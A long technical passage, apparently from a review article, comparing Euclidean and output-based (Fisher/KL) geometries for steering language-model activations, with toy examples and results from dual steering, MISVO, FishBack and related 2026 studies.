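The adaptive method was consistently but only slightly better than the tuned one. For predictions in the wrong language, it closed 9% of the gap between the tuned strength's result and the best possible result on Wikipedia, and 37% on the other sites. Its main advantage is that it needs a tuned strength only as a fallback, for fewer than 0.5% of tokens. The test measured only the next token's script, so we don't know whether the method would also improve the model's written Chinese.

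If the basin account is right, a step's effect depends on whether it crosses a boundary as well as on its length. A short step near the edge of a basin could change the language even if a longer step within the basin would change little. But one tuned strength did almost as well on Wikipedia, so most English activations must lie at fairly similar distances from the Chinese basin. Euclidean distance can therefore be a useful guide to a step's effect along a single direction once calibrated, though the same distance may have a quite different effect along another.

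The speed measurements also use Euclidean distance, at the layer where the points come out. As in the toy model with "king" and "queen", a longer movement there does not necessarily change the predicted words more.

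## What changes at the final layer if distance means change in the predicted words?

At the final layer, a short formula connects the activation to the predicted words, so we can measure the size of a change to the activation by how much it changes the prediction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park, Nief and colleagues, develops this idea and derives from it dual steering, a method that aims to change one concept while changing unrelated words as little as possible.

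Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "father", "mother" and "friend", with unembedding vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last activation is λ = (−0.90, 0.20), which gives the words probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The obvious way to make "mother" as likely as "father" is to add a multiple of (1, 0) to λ until its first entry reaches 0. Both words then have a probability of 0.31, but the probability of "friend" has also risen, from 0.30 to 0.38.

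The step raises the probability of "friend" without changing its score. It multiplies the share of "father" by 0.41 and that of "mother" by 2.45, so their combined share falls from 0.70 to 0.49, and softmax then scales up all three words' shares so that they add to 1. For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues judge steering by probabilities. The 2023 tests of the causal inner product used log-odds, which can stay the same for two unrelated words while the probabilities of both change.

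### KL divergence and the Fisher metric

Let L(λ) be the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by, so that ln P(y) = λ·γ(y) − L(λ). To get the KL divergence from the prediction P₀ at λ₀ to the prediction P at λ, we average ln P₀(y) − ln P(y), weighted by P₀:

KL(P₀ to P) = L(λ) − L(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀)

Here φ(λ₀) is the expected unembedding vector, the average of all the unembedding vectors weighted by their tokens' probabilities. It is also the slope of L at λ₀, so the formula measures how far L at the new activation lies above a straight-line approximation made from the old one. In the example, L falls by 0.45 under the approximation but actually falls by 0.24, so the KL divergence is 0.21.

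Mathematicians call a quantity of this form a Bregman divergence. If L were half the squared length of λ, the formula would give half the squared Euclidean distance. This is the special case in which L curves equally in every direction and at every point, which is not true of the L for softmax.

For a small step Δ, the formula reduces to

KL ≈ ½ Δ·C(λ)Δ

where C(λ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. This matrix is the Fisher metric at λ. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give it a simple interpretation: Δ·C(λ)Δ is the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A step that raises every score equally costs nothing, and a step that changes only the scores of very improbable tokens costs almost nothing.

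In the example, C is [[0.45, 0.15], [0.15, 0.21]]. A step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the prediction by 0.0023 nats, about twice as much as the same step along the second. The size of the change also depends on the starting point. If "father" had a probability of 0.98 and the other words 0.01 each, the step along the first axis would change the prediction by about a ninth as much.

The causal inner product also uses a covariance matrix of unembedding vectors, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it is the same for every prompt. The Fisher metric weights each token by the probability the model assigns it for the next position.

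### Two kinds of straight line

The expected unembedding vector φ can serve as a second set of coordinates for a prediction. Park, Nief and colleagues call these dual coordinates. In the example, φ is (−0.5, 0.3). The first number is the probability of "mother" minus that of "father", and the second is the probability of "friend".

A straight line between activations is usually curved in the dual coordinates, and vice versa. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "father", 0.01 to "mother" and 0.39 to "friend" after one prompt, and the first two are swapped after another prompt. Halfway along the straight line between the two activations, "friend" has a probability of 0.72 and the other words have 0.14 each. If the line is straight in the dual coordinates instead, "friend" still has 0.39 at the midpoint, and "father" and "mother" have about 0.31 each.

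The midpoint between activations multiplies the two predictions together, takes the square root for each word and rescales. A word keeps a high probability only if both predictions support it, so the result is their overlap. The dual midpoint averages the predictions, as if we tossed a coin to decide which one to use. (A real model has many more tokens than dimensions and can't produce every mixture. The dual midpoint is then the prediction with the same expected unembedding vector as the mixture.)

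Each midpoint is the best compromise between the two original predictions under one order of KL divergence. The overlap minimises the average divergence from the compromise to the originals, while the mixture minimises the average divergence from the originals to the compromise. This second average becomes large if the compromise gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under either original.

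### Dual steering

Suppose a probe with weights w measures the concept, and we want the last activation to have a score of c. The shortest-step formula finds the change with the smallest Euclidean length that achieves this. Dual steering instead finds the change that minimises the KL divergence from the original prediction.

If we vary λ, the slope of KL(P₀ to P) is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), because φ is the slope of L. At the minimum, no movement that keeps the score at c can reduce the divergence any further, so this slope must be at right angles to every such movement. The only direction with that property is w itself. The solution therefore satisfies

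φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tw

for some number t. Euclidean steering adds the probe's weights to the activation, while dual steering adds them to the expected unembedding vector.

This removes the type mismatch between probes and activations. An average of unembedding vectors is a function that scores activations, as a probe is, so we can add a probe to the average without choosing an inner product.

Because of this mismatch, the result of Euclidean steering depends on the coordinates we use. Suppose we add each unembedding vector's first entry to its second, so that "father" becomes (−1, −1), "mother" becomes (1, 1) and "friend" stays at (0, 1). We also adjust the activation so that all the scores, and therefore the model's predictions, stay the same. The probe (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), and adding a multiple of it to the activation until "father" and "mother" are equal now raises "friend" to 0.49. Dual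 steering leaves "friend" at 0.30 in both versions.

In the original coordinates, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Before steering | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "father" | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "mother" | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "friend" | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Last activation | (−0.90, 0.20) | (0, 0.20) | (0, −0.15) |
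| Dual coordinates | (−0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0.38) | (0, 0.3) |
| Euclidean length of the step | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0.212 | 0.198 |

Dual steering moves the activation further but changes the prediction less. The extra distance comes from lowering the score for "friend", which offsets the boost softmax would otherwise give that word.

### Why the least total change spares unrelated words

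Minimising the total change in the prediction would be of little use if it also reduced the change we want. Park, Nief and colleagues show that this does not happen under two assumptions. First, the probe must be good enough that its score alone determines the probability of the concept, here the odds of "mother" over "father". Second, the prediction must be factorisable, meaning that all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "father"/"mother" and "uncle"/"aunt", have the same odds.

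The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

KL = (original probability of all the pairs) × (change in the concept) + (off-target change)

To calculate the off-target change, we treat each pair as a single item and compare the probabilities of these items and of all the other words before and after steering. The original probability of the pairs is already fixed, and fixing the probe's score also fixes the change in the concept. Only the off-target change can then vary, so the steering with the smallest total change also has the smallest off-target change. In the example, the fixed part of the total is 0.198, and the off-target change is zero with dual steering and 0.014 with Euclidean steering.

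The ranking reverses if we measure the KL divergence from the steered prediction to the original: Euclidean steering scores 0.236 and dual steering 0.250. This order weights the change in the concept by the pairs' probability *after* steering, so a method can lower its score by moving probability from the pairs to words like "friend". Dual steering therefore isn't the least change by every definition. The argument for it is that the order it uses penalises this leakage.

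### Four ways to turn a probe into a step

The first small step of dual steering is a multiple of C(λ)⁻¹w. It is the cheapest step, measured by the Fisher metric, that raises the probe's score by a given amount. Each of the other geometries has its own cheapest step for the same probe:

| What the step keeps small | Step for a probe w |
|---|---|
| Euclidean length | w |
| Mahalanobis length, using the covariance Σ of the activations | Σw |
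| Change in scores, counting all tokens equally (causal inner product) | Cov(γ)⁻¹w |
| Change in predicted probabilities (Fisher metric) | C(λ)⁻¹w |

If the model gave every token the same probability, the last two rows would match. Reversing the formula for the best linear classifier, as in the second row, turns that probe back into a multiple of the difference in means.

The conversion matters more for some concepts than for others. When Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at matched side effects, the direction that best detected truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detecting direction steered about as well as the difference in means, or slightly better.

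### Taking the steps in practice

In the three-word example, we could calculate the new activation directly from the new probabilities. With a real vocabulary, no simple formula converts dual coordinates back into an activation, so the algorithm takes many small steps and recalculates C(λ) after each one. In the example, the path starts in the direction (1, −0.71) and gradually turns until it runs along (1, 0).

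Sometimes the activation we are looking for doesn't exist. Dual coordinates are averages of unembedding vectors, so they can't leave the region those vectors enclose, here a triangle. If "friend" stays at 0.30, "mother" can't rise above 0.70. Adding more of w would take the dual coordinates outside the triangle, where they match no activation.

Real predictions are often close to such a wall from the start. Suppose the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle". The matrix C(λ) then describes hardly anything except the difference between these two words. It contains almost no information about the step from "father" to "mother", and the equation C(λ)v = w may have no solution. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore solve

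(C(λ) + αI)v = w

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number. They move the activation a fixed distance along v, recalculate C(λ) and repeat. When the prediction is too concentrated, the added term pushes the activation towards less certain predictions. "Mother" and "aunt" then gain enough probability to register in C(λ), and the following steps can transfer probability to them.

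This repair brings back some Euclidean geometry, because the identity matrix gives the ordinary dot product. With α = 1, the first step in the example would run along (1, −0.12), close to plain Euclidean steering. With α = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, it runs along (1, −0.70). But when the model is most certain of its prediction, C(λ) is nearly zero, so even a small α determines the direction and the algorithm is at its most Euclidean.

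Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so computing the full matrix at every step is slow. Park, Nief and colleagues use only the 20,000 most probable tokens, which makes almost no difference to the matrix. They then solve the equation approximately, without inverting the matrix, using 20 rounds of a standard method.

### Tests on words and images

The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B and covered three changes of verb form (such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran") and the change from English to French. Park, Nief and colleagues collected more than 300 pairs of tokens and took activations from 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They kept only the activations for which the three most likely tokens all belonged to the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

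They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to pictures. The caption's vector serves as the last activation, and the vector of each picture in a fixed collection serves as an unembedding vector. Softmax gives the probability that each picture fits the caption. They could then try to use steering to turn dogs into cats or carrots into broccoli in photographs, or to change the colour of shapes in generated images, without affecting anything else in the picture.

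For each concept they computed two directions, the usual difference in means and the difference between the means of the dual coordinates. They steered along each direction with both methods until the concept's probability reached 0.9999. During steering they recorded the total probability of the pairs, the off-target KL divergence and how much the ranking of the other items changed.

Both methods raised the concept's probability to nearly 1. At the same concept probability, dual steering generally preserved the rest of the prediction better on all three measures. Euclidean steering often gave substantial probability to unrelated tokens partway through the steering.

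The three-word example shows why the damage appears partway. If we keep adding (1, 0) after "father" and "mother" become equal, the prediction eventually reaches 0.1 for "father", 0.6 for "mother" and 0.3 for "friend". Dual steering also reaches this prediction, so a comparison at this point alone would show no difference between the methods.

### Where Euclidean steering did as well

With the ordinary difference in means, Euclidean steering kept the pairs' total probability nearly constant for several concepts, and in those cases its off-target KL divergence was about as low as possible. It still changed the ranking of unrelated items more than dual steering did. This exception matters because adding a difference in means to an activation is the most common form of steering.

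It also fits the distinction between functions and steps. A difference in means is already a step, whereas a difference between average dual coordinates is a function, which Euclidean steering wrongly treats as a step. Park, Nief and colleagues treat both differences as probes because both separate the two groups well on new text. But their results are much stronger evidence against adding a probe to an activation than against adding a difference in means.

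They explain the exception by two conditions. The original prediction puts nearly all its probability on the pairs, and the steering direction raises the score of every word in the pairs more than that of any other word. To see why the second condition matters, suppose "father" has a probability of 0.99, "friend" 0.01 and "mother" one in a million. If we steer along (1, 0) until "father" and "mother" are equally likely, the probability of "friend" rises to 0.83, because the score for "father" has to fall a long way before it equals the score for "mother". If we steer along (1, −2) instead, the score for "friend" falls faster than the score for "father", and the probability of "friend" drops almost to zero. A good difference in means may include this correction because it comes from real contexts, and unrelated words are improbable in both sets of contexts.

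### A test on whole responses

Park, Nief and colleagues measured one prediction at a time, whereas Entesari and colleagues used the Fisher metric while a model wrote complete answers. Their method, MISVO, adds a different vector to the last activation at each position in the response. It generates a batch of answers, scores them with a separate program, and adjusts the vectors to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty based on the Fisher metric discourages large changes to the predictions. Most runs repeated this cycle either 16 times with 16 answers per batch or 32 times with 32 answers per batch.

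Changing one word also changes every prediction after it, and the penalty does not include these later changes. Entesari and colleagues prove that this omission matters little when the steering vectors are small. The slope of the true divergence over the whole answer grows in proportion to the size of the vectors, while the error in the penalty's slope grows with the square of that size.

On 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, MISVO found higher-scoring answers than best-of-N on all four models. Best-of-N generates the same number of answers without steering and keeps the best. On programming problems, MISVO did better than best-of-N on two models and equally well on the third. Another steering method, AISP, did better than MISVO on one model in the preference task.

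Entesari and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the predictions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts, by summing the KL divergence over all positions in each response.

| Method | Reward | Total length of the steering vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same method, Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Same method, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
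| Same method, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

Vector length was a poor guide to how much the predictions changed. AISP's vectors were nearly eight times as long as MISVO's, and their KL divergence was about six times as high. If KL divergence had grown with the square of length, as it does for small steps in one direction, it would have been about 60 times as high.

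The table doesn't show that the Fisher penalty is better than a Euclidean one of suitable strength. The Euclidean penalty allowed so little steering that the predictions barely changed, and a weaker one might have found a better balance. Dividing each KL divergence by the squared length of the vectors gives almost the same figure for the two penalties, so there is no sign that the Fisher penalty found directions that change the predictions less for the same length. A fair test would adjust both penalties until they produced the same KL divergence and then compare the rewards. The reward also came from the program that guided the search, so we don't know whether people would prefer MISVO's answers.

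### What dual steering depends on

The theorem's assumptions hold only roughly in practice. When Park, Nief and colleagues compared steered activations with natural ones that had the same probe score, the steered ones usually gave the concept a lower probability. So the score alone didn't determine the concept's probability, and a researcher who steered to a chosen score would usually get less of the concept than expected.

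Real predictions needn't be factorisable either. A story might make "mother" as likely as "father" but "uncle" much likelier than "aunt". When the odds differ like this, the KL divergence no longer splits into two parts, and the least total change may not be the least off-target change. A picture can also contain both a dog and a cat, in which case it has no counterpart in a change from dogs to cats. Park, Nief and colleagues treat such pictures as neutral items that steering should leave alone. They also note that Euclidean steering can shift probability to unrelated words whether or not predictions are factorisable.

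Steering the final layer has limited practical value. No later computation uses the last activation, so changing it affects the rest of the text only through the token the model outputs. If we can list all the word pairs, we can move probability from "father" to "mother" and from "uncle" to "aunt", leaving all other probabilities unchanged. Dual steering is useful when we have a probe but no complete list.

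Most steering happens at earlier layers, where the final-layer matrix doesn't work unchanged. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) computed the matrix from middle-layer activations in standard transformers and found that it had an effective rank of only 8 in a space of 516 dimensions. It would therefore give most steps there a length close to zero. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how a step at an earlier layer changes the final-layer activation, and applies the Fisher metric to that change.

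## Can the same output-based distance be used in the middle layers?

When we add a step at a middle layer, the remaining layers may stretch, shrink or rotate it before it reaches the final layer. Wang and colleagues account for this in FishBack. The mathematics is short, but the calculation takes a lot of compute, and the gains in large models have so far been moderate.

### Carrying the metric back through the layers

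Let h be a middle-layer activation and δ a small step added to it. The matrix J holds the rate at which each entry of the last activation changes with each entry of h, so the last activation moves by about Jδ. Write H for the Fisher metric at the final layer (the matrix C(λ) in the previous section). The change in the prediction is then

KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)·H(Jδ) = ½ δ·Gδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is called the pullback metric. It measures a step at the middle layer by how much the step changes the predicted words.

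A probe on the last activation also gives a probe for small steps at the middle layer. If the last-activation probe has weights w, the step δ changes its score by w·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀw)·δ, so the middle-layer probe is q = Jᵀw.

We want the step that changes the probe's score by ρ and the prediction as little as possible. As in dual steering, the slope of the cost, here Gδ, must be a multiple of the probe at the minimum. This gives

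δ = ρG⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q)

and a cost of ρ²/(2q·G⁻¹q). At the last layer J is the identity matrix, and the formula gives the first small step of dual steering.

Suppose H is the identity matrix and the later layers multiply the first entry of an activation by 10 and leave the second unchanged. Then G is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. Let the pulled-back probe be q = (1, 1), and suppose we want to change its score by 0.1.

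| Step | Value | Euclidean length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest Euclidean step | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.126 |
| Least change in prediction | (0.001, 0.099) | 0.099 | 0.005 |

Both steps raise the score by 0.1. The Euclidean step changes both entries equally, although a change to the first has a hundred times the effect on KL divergence as the same change to the second. The best step changes almost only the second entry. It is 40% longer than the Euclidean step but changes the prediction about a twenty-fifth as much.

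The size of this gain depends on both the probe and the metric. When q = (0, 1), the Euclidean step already runs along the second entry, so it is identical to the corrected step and there is no gain.

### A 97% deviation from Euclidean

Wang and colleagues calculated G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. To measure how far G is from a Euclidean metric, they found the multiple of the identity matrix that best approximates G and divided the size of the error by the size of G. The result was more than 97% at all four layers they tested.

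They also prove that the deviation always equals √(1 − r/d), where d is the number of dimensions and r is the participation ratio. To compute r, we square the sum of G's eigenvalues and divide by the sum of their squares. Each eigenvalue is the squared output-based distance of a unit step along one of G's own axes (100 and 1 in the example). If 30 of the 768 directions affected the output equally and the rest had no effect, r would be 30 and the deviation 98%. The 97% deviation therefore means that few directions have much effect on the output.

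The deviation doesn't measure how much worse Euclidean steering will be. In the example with 100 and 1, the deviation is 70% for every probe, but the Euclidean step changes the output, as measured by G, 25 times as much as necessary for q = (1, 1) and no more than necessary for q = (0, 1). Wang and colleagues prove that the gain from using G depends on how the probe is spread over the metric's axes, and that it can't exceed about a quarter of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Small that limit is above 12 million, but the median gain they measured was 1.3.

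The effect on the output is concentrated in fewer directions at earlier layers. Using a related measure based on entropy, Wang and colleagues counted about 131 effective directions at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small and 18 at layer 3. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest less than doubled from layer 11 to layer 3, so most of the spread in eigenvalues is already present just before the output. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B they found three to six effective directions out of 4,096, though their approximation kept only 50 directions.

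### FishBack on three verb forms

The formula needs two adjustments before it works on a real model. Since many of G's eigenvalues are nearly zero, FishBack adds a multiple of the identity matrix to G, as dual steering does. It sets that multiple to the median positive eigenvalue, so that rescaling all the activations doesn't change the result. It also fixes the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and uses the formula only to choose the direction of the rest of the step. This guarantees progress towards the target even when the formula alone would give a step that barely moves the concept. FishBack takes 30 steps and updates the direction after each one.

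Wang and colleagues tested the same three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "ran", as in the dual-steering experiments, and chose passages of web text by nearly the same rule. They used each method to raise the probability of the new form to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each level they removed the concept's verb forms from the prediction, rescaled the other tokens' probabilities to add to 1, and measured how far these had moved from their original values.

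The baselines were contrastive activation addition, activation addition, inference-time intervention, ReFT (the family that includes LoReFT) and Representation Surgery. Wang and colleagues also ran FishBack with G replaced by the identity matrix, so that it steered along q. The table gives each alternative's median off-target change as a multiple of FishBack's. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

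| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual baselines | 1.42–6.52 | 2.2–3.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| Best baseline for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Same procedure with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

In GPT-2 Small, contrastive activation addition came closest to FishBack, at 1.42, and activation addition did worst, at 6.52. Some of FishBack's lead over the baselines comes from information they don't use. It calculates a new q for every prompt from the list of verb pairs, while each baseline applies one fixed direction to all prompts. The comparison in the last row is without this advantage, so it is the best evidence about the metric itself.

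The median of 2.45 for Qwen is less reliable than the 1.79 for Llama because it describes a minority of cases. A case counts only if both methods reach the target, and on Qwen the Euclidean version reached only 23–36% of targets, compared with 68–75% for FishBack. Both reached at least 98% on Llama.

Using the final-layer metric unchanged at these layers worked badly. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, the metric gave a direction almost parallel to q, so it steered much like the Euclidean version. In GPT-2 Small, the metric did change the direction, but the Euclidean version caused less off-target change at three of the four layers.

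### Why the gain disappears in deeper layers

About three-quarters of the way through the larger models, FishBack no longer had a significant advantage over the Euclidean version. Across all baselines, one of 18 comparisons remained significant in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the metric becoming more even, which leaves less to correct. That fits Qwen, where the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest fell from about 18,000 at layer 18 to 2,900 at layer 27. It fits Llama less well, because the ratio hardly changed between layers 16 and 24, from 4,000 to 3,900, while the number of significant comparisons fell from ten to one.

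The fixed cosine may contribute to the lost advantage in these deep layers. The formula's direction had a median cosine with q of 0.82 in Llama and 0.87 in Qwen, but FishBack turned the step to a cosine of 0.5. In the two-entry example, the best step has a cosine of 0.71 with q, and forcing it to 0.5 raises the cost from 0.005 to 0.076, which removes most of the advantage over the Euclidean step. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a larger cosine would restore the advantage in the deep layers.

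They found that the remaining gain appeared in the cases where their theory predicts it. In the deepest layers, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen with a measure of how strongly the probe's direction affects the output. There was no such relation in the early layers. GPT-2 Small behaved differently, with all 18 comparisons significant at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

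### What the comparison leaves out

In theory, under the same assumptions as dual steering, FishBack should cause the least off-target change of every kind, including probability that leaks from the verbs to other words. The reported measure leaves this leakage out because it rescales the other words' probabilities before comparing them. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", the measure would be zero for every method, since "friend" is the only other word. Wang and colleagues reply that the part they measure dominates when the concept's tokens have little probability. But they chose passages where those tokens had a probability of at least 0.7, so the measured part has a weight of at most 0.3 in the total.

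G also covers only the next token. A changed activation in a middle layer remains available to attention heads at later positions, so it can affect the rest of the text in ways that G doesn't measure. The tests covered only single predictions, not generated text.

Some steps have zero length under G because they don't affect the next token, however far they take an activation from its normal range. One way to exclude them would be to allow only steps along the surface where natural activations lie. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) defines a Fisher metric restricted to such a surface at the final layer, but presents it as a theory of representation rather than a steering method.

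The small-step approximation may still give a good direction when the steps are large. Wang and colleagues built an artificial softmax model in which they could calculate the best direction exactly. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the longest step for which they could guarantee an accurate estimate of the KL divergence. Even so, the median cosine between FishBack's direction and the best one was at least 0.997.

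The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter model is too large for the exact calculation, so FishBack uses the 1,000 most likely tokens, keeps 50 directions and calculates J only at the starting point. Setting up one steered prediction still takes the equivalent of about 280 passes through the remaining layers, and the 30 steps add about 60 more, whereas steering with a fixed vector takes one addition.

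### Does adding a difference in means assume a Euclidean metric?

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures of common steering methods to a hidden assumption that activation space is Euclidean. This is fair for adding a probe's weights but misleading for contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed multiple of a difference in means and so needs no inner product.

They argue that adding a vector v is the shortest step, in Euclidean length, that raises the score of a probe with weights v by a given amount. That is true, but the same step is also the shortest in Mahalanobis length for the probe Σ⁻¹v. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues themselves note that we can write any useful steering direction as the best step for some probe and some metric, so finding one such pair tells us little.

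*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) derives difference-in-means steering as one step of gradient ascent, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer the Euclidean inner product. It starts from a score for how much more an activation resembles the target texts than the source texts, then moves the activation in the direction where the score rises fastest. If the dot product measures resemblance, this direction is the difference in means, Δμ. Finding the direction of fastest rise also requires an inner product. If we use another inner product, with matrix M, for both steps, the score for an activation x becomes x·MΔμ and the direction is M⁻¹MΔμ = Δμ. The matrix cancels, so every choice of inner product gives the same vector.

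Changing a concept with a difference in means can still affect other words far more than necessary, because the vector isn't constructed to minimise that effect. The size of the effect depends on the vector's direction. With G again having 100 and 1 on its diagonal and q = (1, 1), steering along (0, 1) until the score has risen by 0.1 has an effect of 0.005, almost the minimum. Steering along (1, 0) for the same rise has an effect of 0.5, about four times that of the Euclidean step.

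Wang and colleagues prove that any other step with the right effect on the probe changes the output more than the best step does, by half the squared length, under G, of the difference between the two steps. Cosine similarity to the best step is therefore a poor guide to how much a step changes the output, just as it was a poor guide to whether two vectors steer alike. Entesari and colleagues prove a similar formula for the KL divergence between the predictions that two small steering vectors produce at the last layer, which gives a direct way to compare the vectors' effects.

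### Predicting the gain and reusing the step

The computation FishBack needs would matter less if we could calculate a step once and reuse it on many prompts. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) first checked whether G predicts the effects of steering, then tried reusing steps in this way.

Picozzi found that the basic formula, ½δ·Gδ, predicted the measured KL divergence well for small steps. In 99 tests at three depths in 11 models, which had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

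Picozzi then used G to predict how much more off-target change a Euclidean step would cause than a corrected one with the same effect on the target. In about 3,500 tests, the corrected step's measured advantage was typically 97% of the predicted one. Averaged over models, the measured advantage fell from 92% of the prediction for the smallest steps to 76% for the largest, as we would expect from a formula derived for small steps. The advantage was greatest at early and middle layers and shrank towards the output.

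When Picozzi recalculated both directions after every step, the Euclidean path accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the corrected one. These ratios are far higher than FishBack's, but the two studies measured different things. Picozzi added up the changes between successive predictions along the path, including the change in the target, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only how the other words' probabilities differed at the end. The models and concepts also differed, and Picozzi didn't fix the cosine between the step and q.

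To make a reusable vector, Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts whose predictions should stay the same, then calculated one step from four "donor" prompts. The vector was meant to make a model prefer true answers or flatter its user less. Adding it to eight new prompts required no further gradient calculations, and shifted the average preference in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength, across four models.

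On continuations of the reference prompts, the corrected vector caused about a sixth to a third as much KL divergence as a Euclidean one with the same effect on the donors. This is promising because steering with the finished vector takes no more compute than ordinary additive steering. But the continuations came from the same four prompts that Picozzi used to build the average metric, so the test doesn't show that the corrected vector has less effect on unrelated text in general.

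G can also estimate the effect of deleting part of an activation. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, to run 303 tests on a 410-million-parameter model, deleting a single feature each time. The effect predicted from G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. The feature's activation strength, which requires no metric, had a correlation of 0.896, so it was nearly good enough for ranking features by their effect.

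### Learning a cheaper metric

Another way to save time is to train a small network to approximate the metric. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) did this in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and for similar tasks with months, letters and ages. They worked at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network, the encoder, to turn each activation into a shorter list of numbers, so that the Euclidean distance between two lists matches the distance between the model's two predictions. They measured the distance between predictions with Hellinger distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. For small changes, its square is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it leads to the same geometry as the Fisher metric apart from scale. The predictions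 covered only the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, and one category for everything else.

The length of a step is then how far it moves the encoder's output. To steer from one answer to another, Oozeer and colleagues placed 50 points between the average activations for the two answers and adjusted them until the path was as short as possible under this metric.

For weekdays, they also found the shortest paths under the exact pullback metric. This took about three minutes for each pair of days, compared with 30 seconds for the learned version. The two sets of paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This is close, but paths with the same endpoints would also agree if both stayed near the straight line between them. The experiment did not include a straight line through the full activation space for comparison.

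The main results compare the learned paths with a straight line and with a curve drawn through the average activations for all the answers. The scores measure how far the predictions along a path are from the unsteered model's, so lower is better.

| Task | Possible answers | Learned metric | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.0085 | 0.101 |
| Months | 12 | 0.046 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
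| Ages | 91 | 0.531 | 0.188 |

The learned metric did much better on the two tasks with few answers and worse on the two larger tasks. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines score well on those two partly because they have little effect on the model. Lack of data could be another reason, since with 1,000 training examples, the encoder for the age task had only about 11 per answer.

Even where the learned method did better, the metric may have contributed little. The method replaced the whole activation, whereas the baselines changed only its components along 64 directions. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. The learned paths also gave the target answer a higher probability at the end on every task because they ended exactly at the target's average activation, as any path through the full space would.

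Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders that worked within the same 64 directions as the baselines, some of them on distances between predictions. All 22 versions scored within 0.001 of the straight line. The improvement therefore seems more likely to come from replacing the full activation than from the learned metric.

### Output distances agree across models

Distances between predictions have another advantage over distances between activations, which is that we can compare them across models with different layers and dimensions. Picozzi gave ten models the openings of 200 sentences from Wikipedia. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers and two other kinds of network. For every pair of openings, Picozzi calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between a model's two next-token predictions, P and Q:

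d = 2 arccos(sum of √(P(y)Q(y)) over all tokens y)

The distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.93 in both directions. Chentsov proved that the metric behind this distance is the only one, up to scale, that stays the same under every change of description that loses no statistical information.

Picozzi then checked whether different models ranked the pairs of openings in the same order, from nearest to furthest. For pairs of models from different families with different vocabularies, the average rank correlation was 0.88. Ranking the pairs of openings by cosine distance between activations instead gave 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. The result doesn't seem to depend on how models split text into tokens. When Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text, the agreement across vocabularies was 0.91.

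We should expect high agreement between models that have all learned to predict the same language. Picozzi proves that agreement must increase as their predictions approach the true probabilities. The figure of 0.88 therefore reflects what the models were trained to do more than it reflects their middle layers. The lower figures for activations might also rise if we centred or standardised the activations first, since a few large entries can dominate cosine similarity.

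Picozzi's other argument against activation distances is that an invertible linear map, undone before the next layer, could change them without changing any prediction, so a model's behaviour alone doesn't determine them. But because of normalisation, a transformer's existing weights generally can't absorb such a map unless it preserves Euclidean distance, so a particular model still has definite activation distances.

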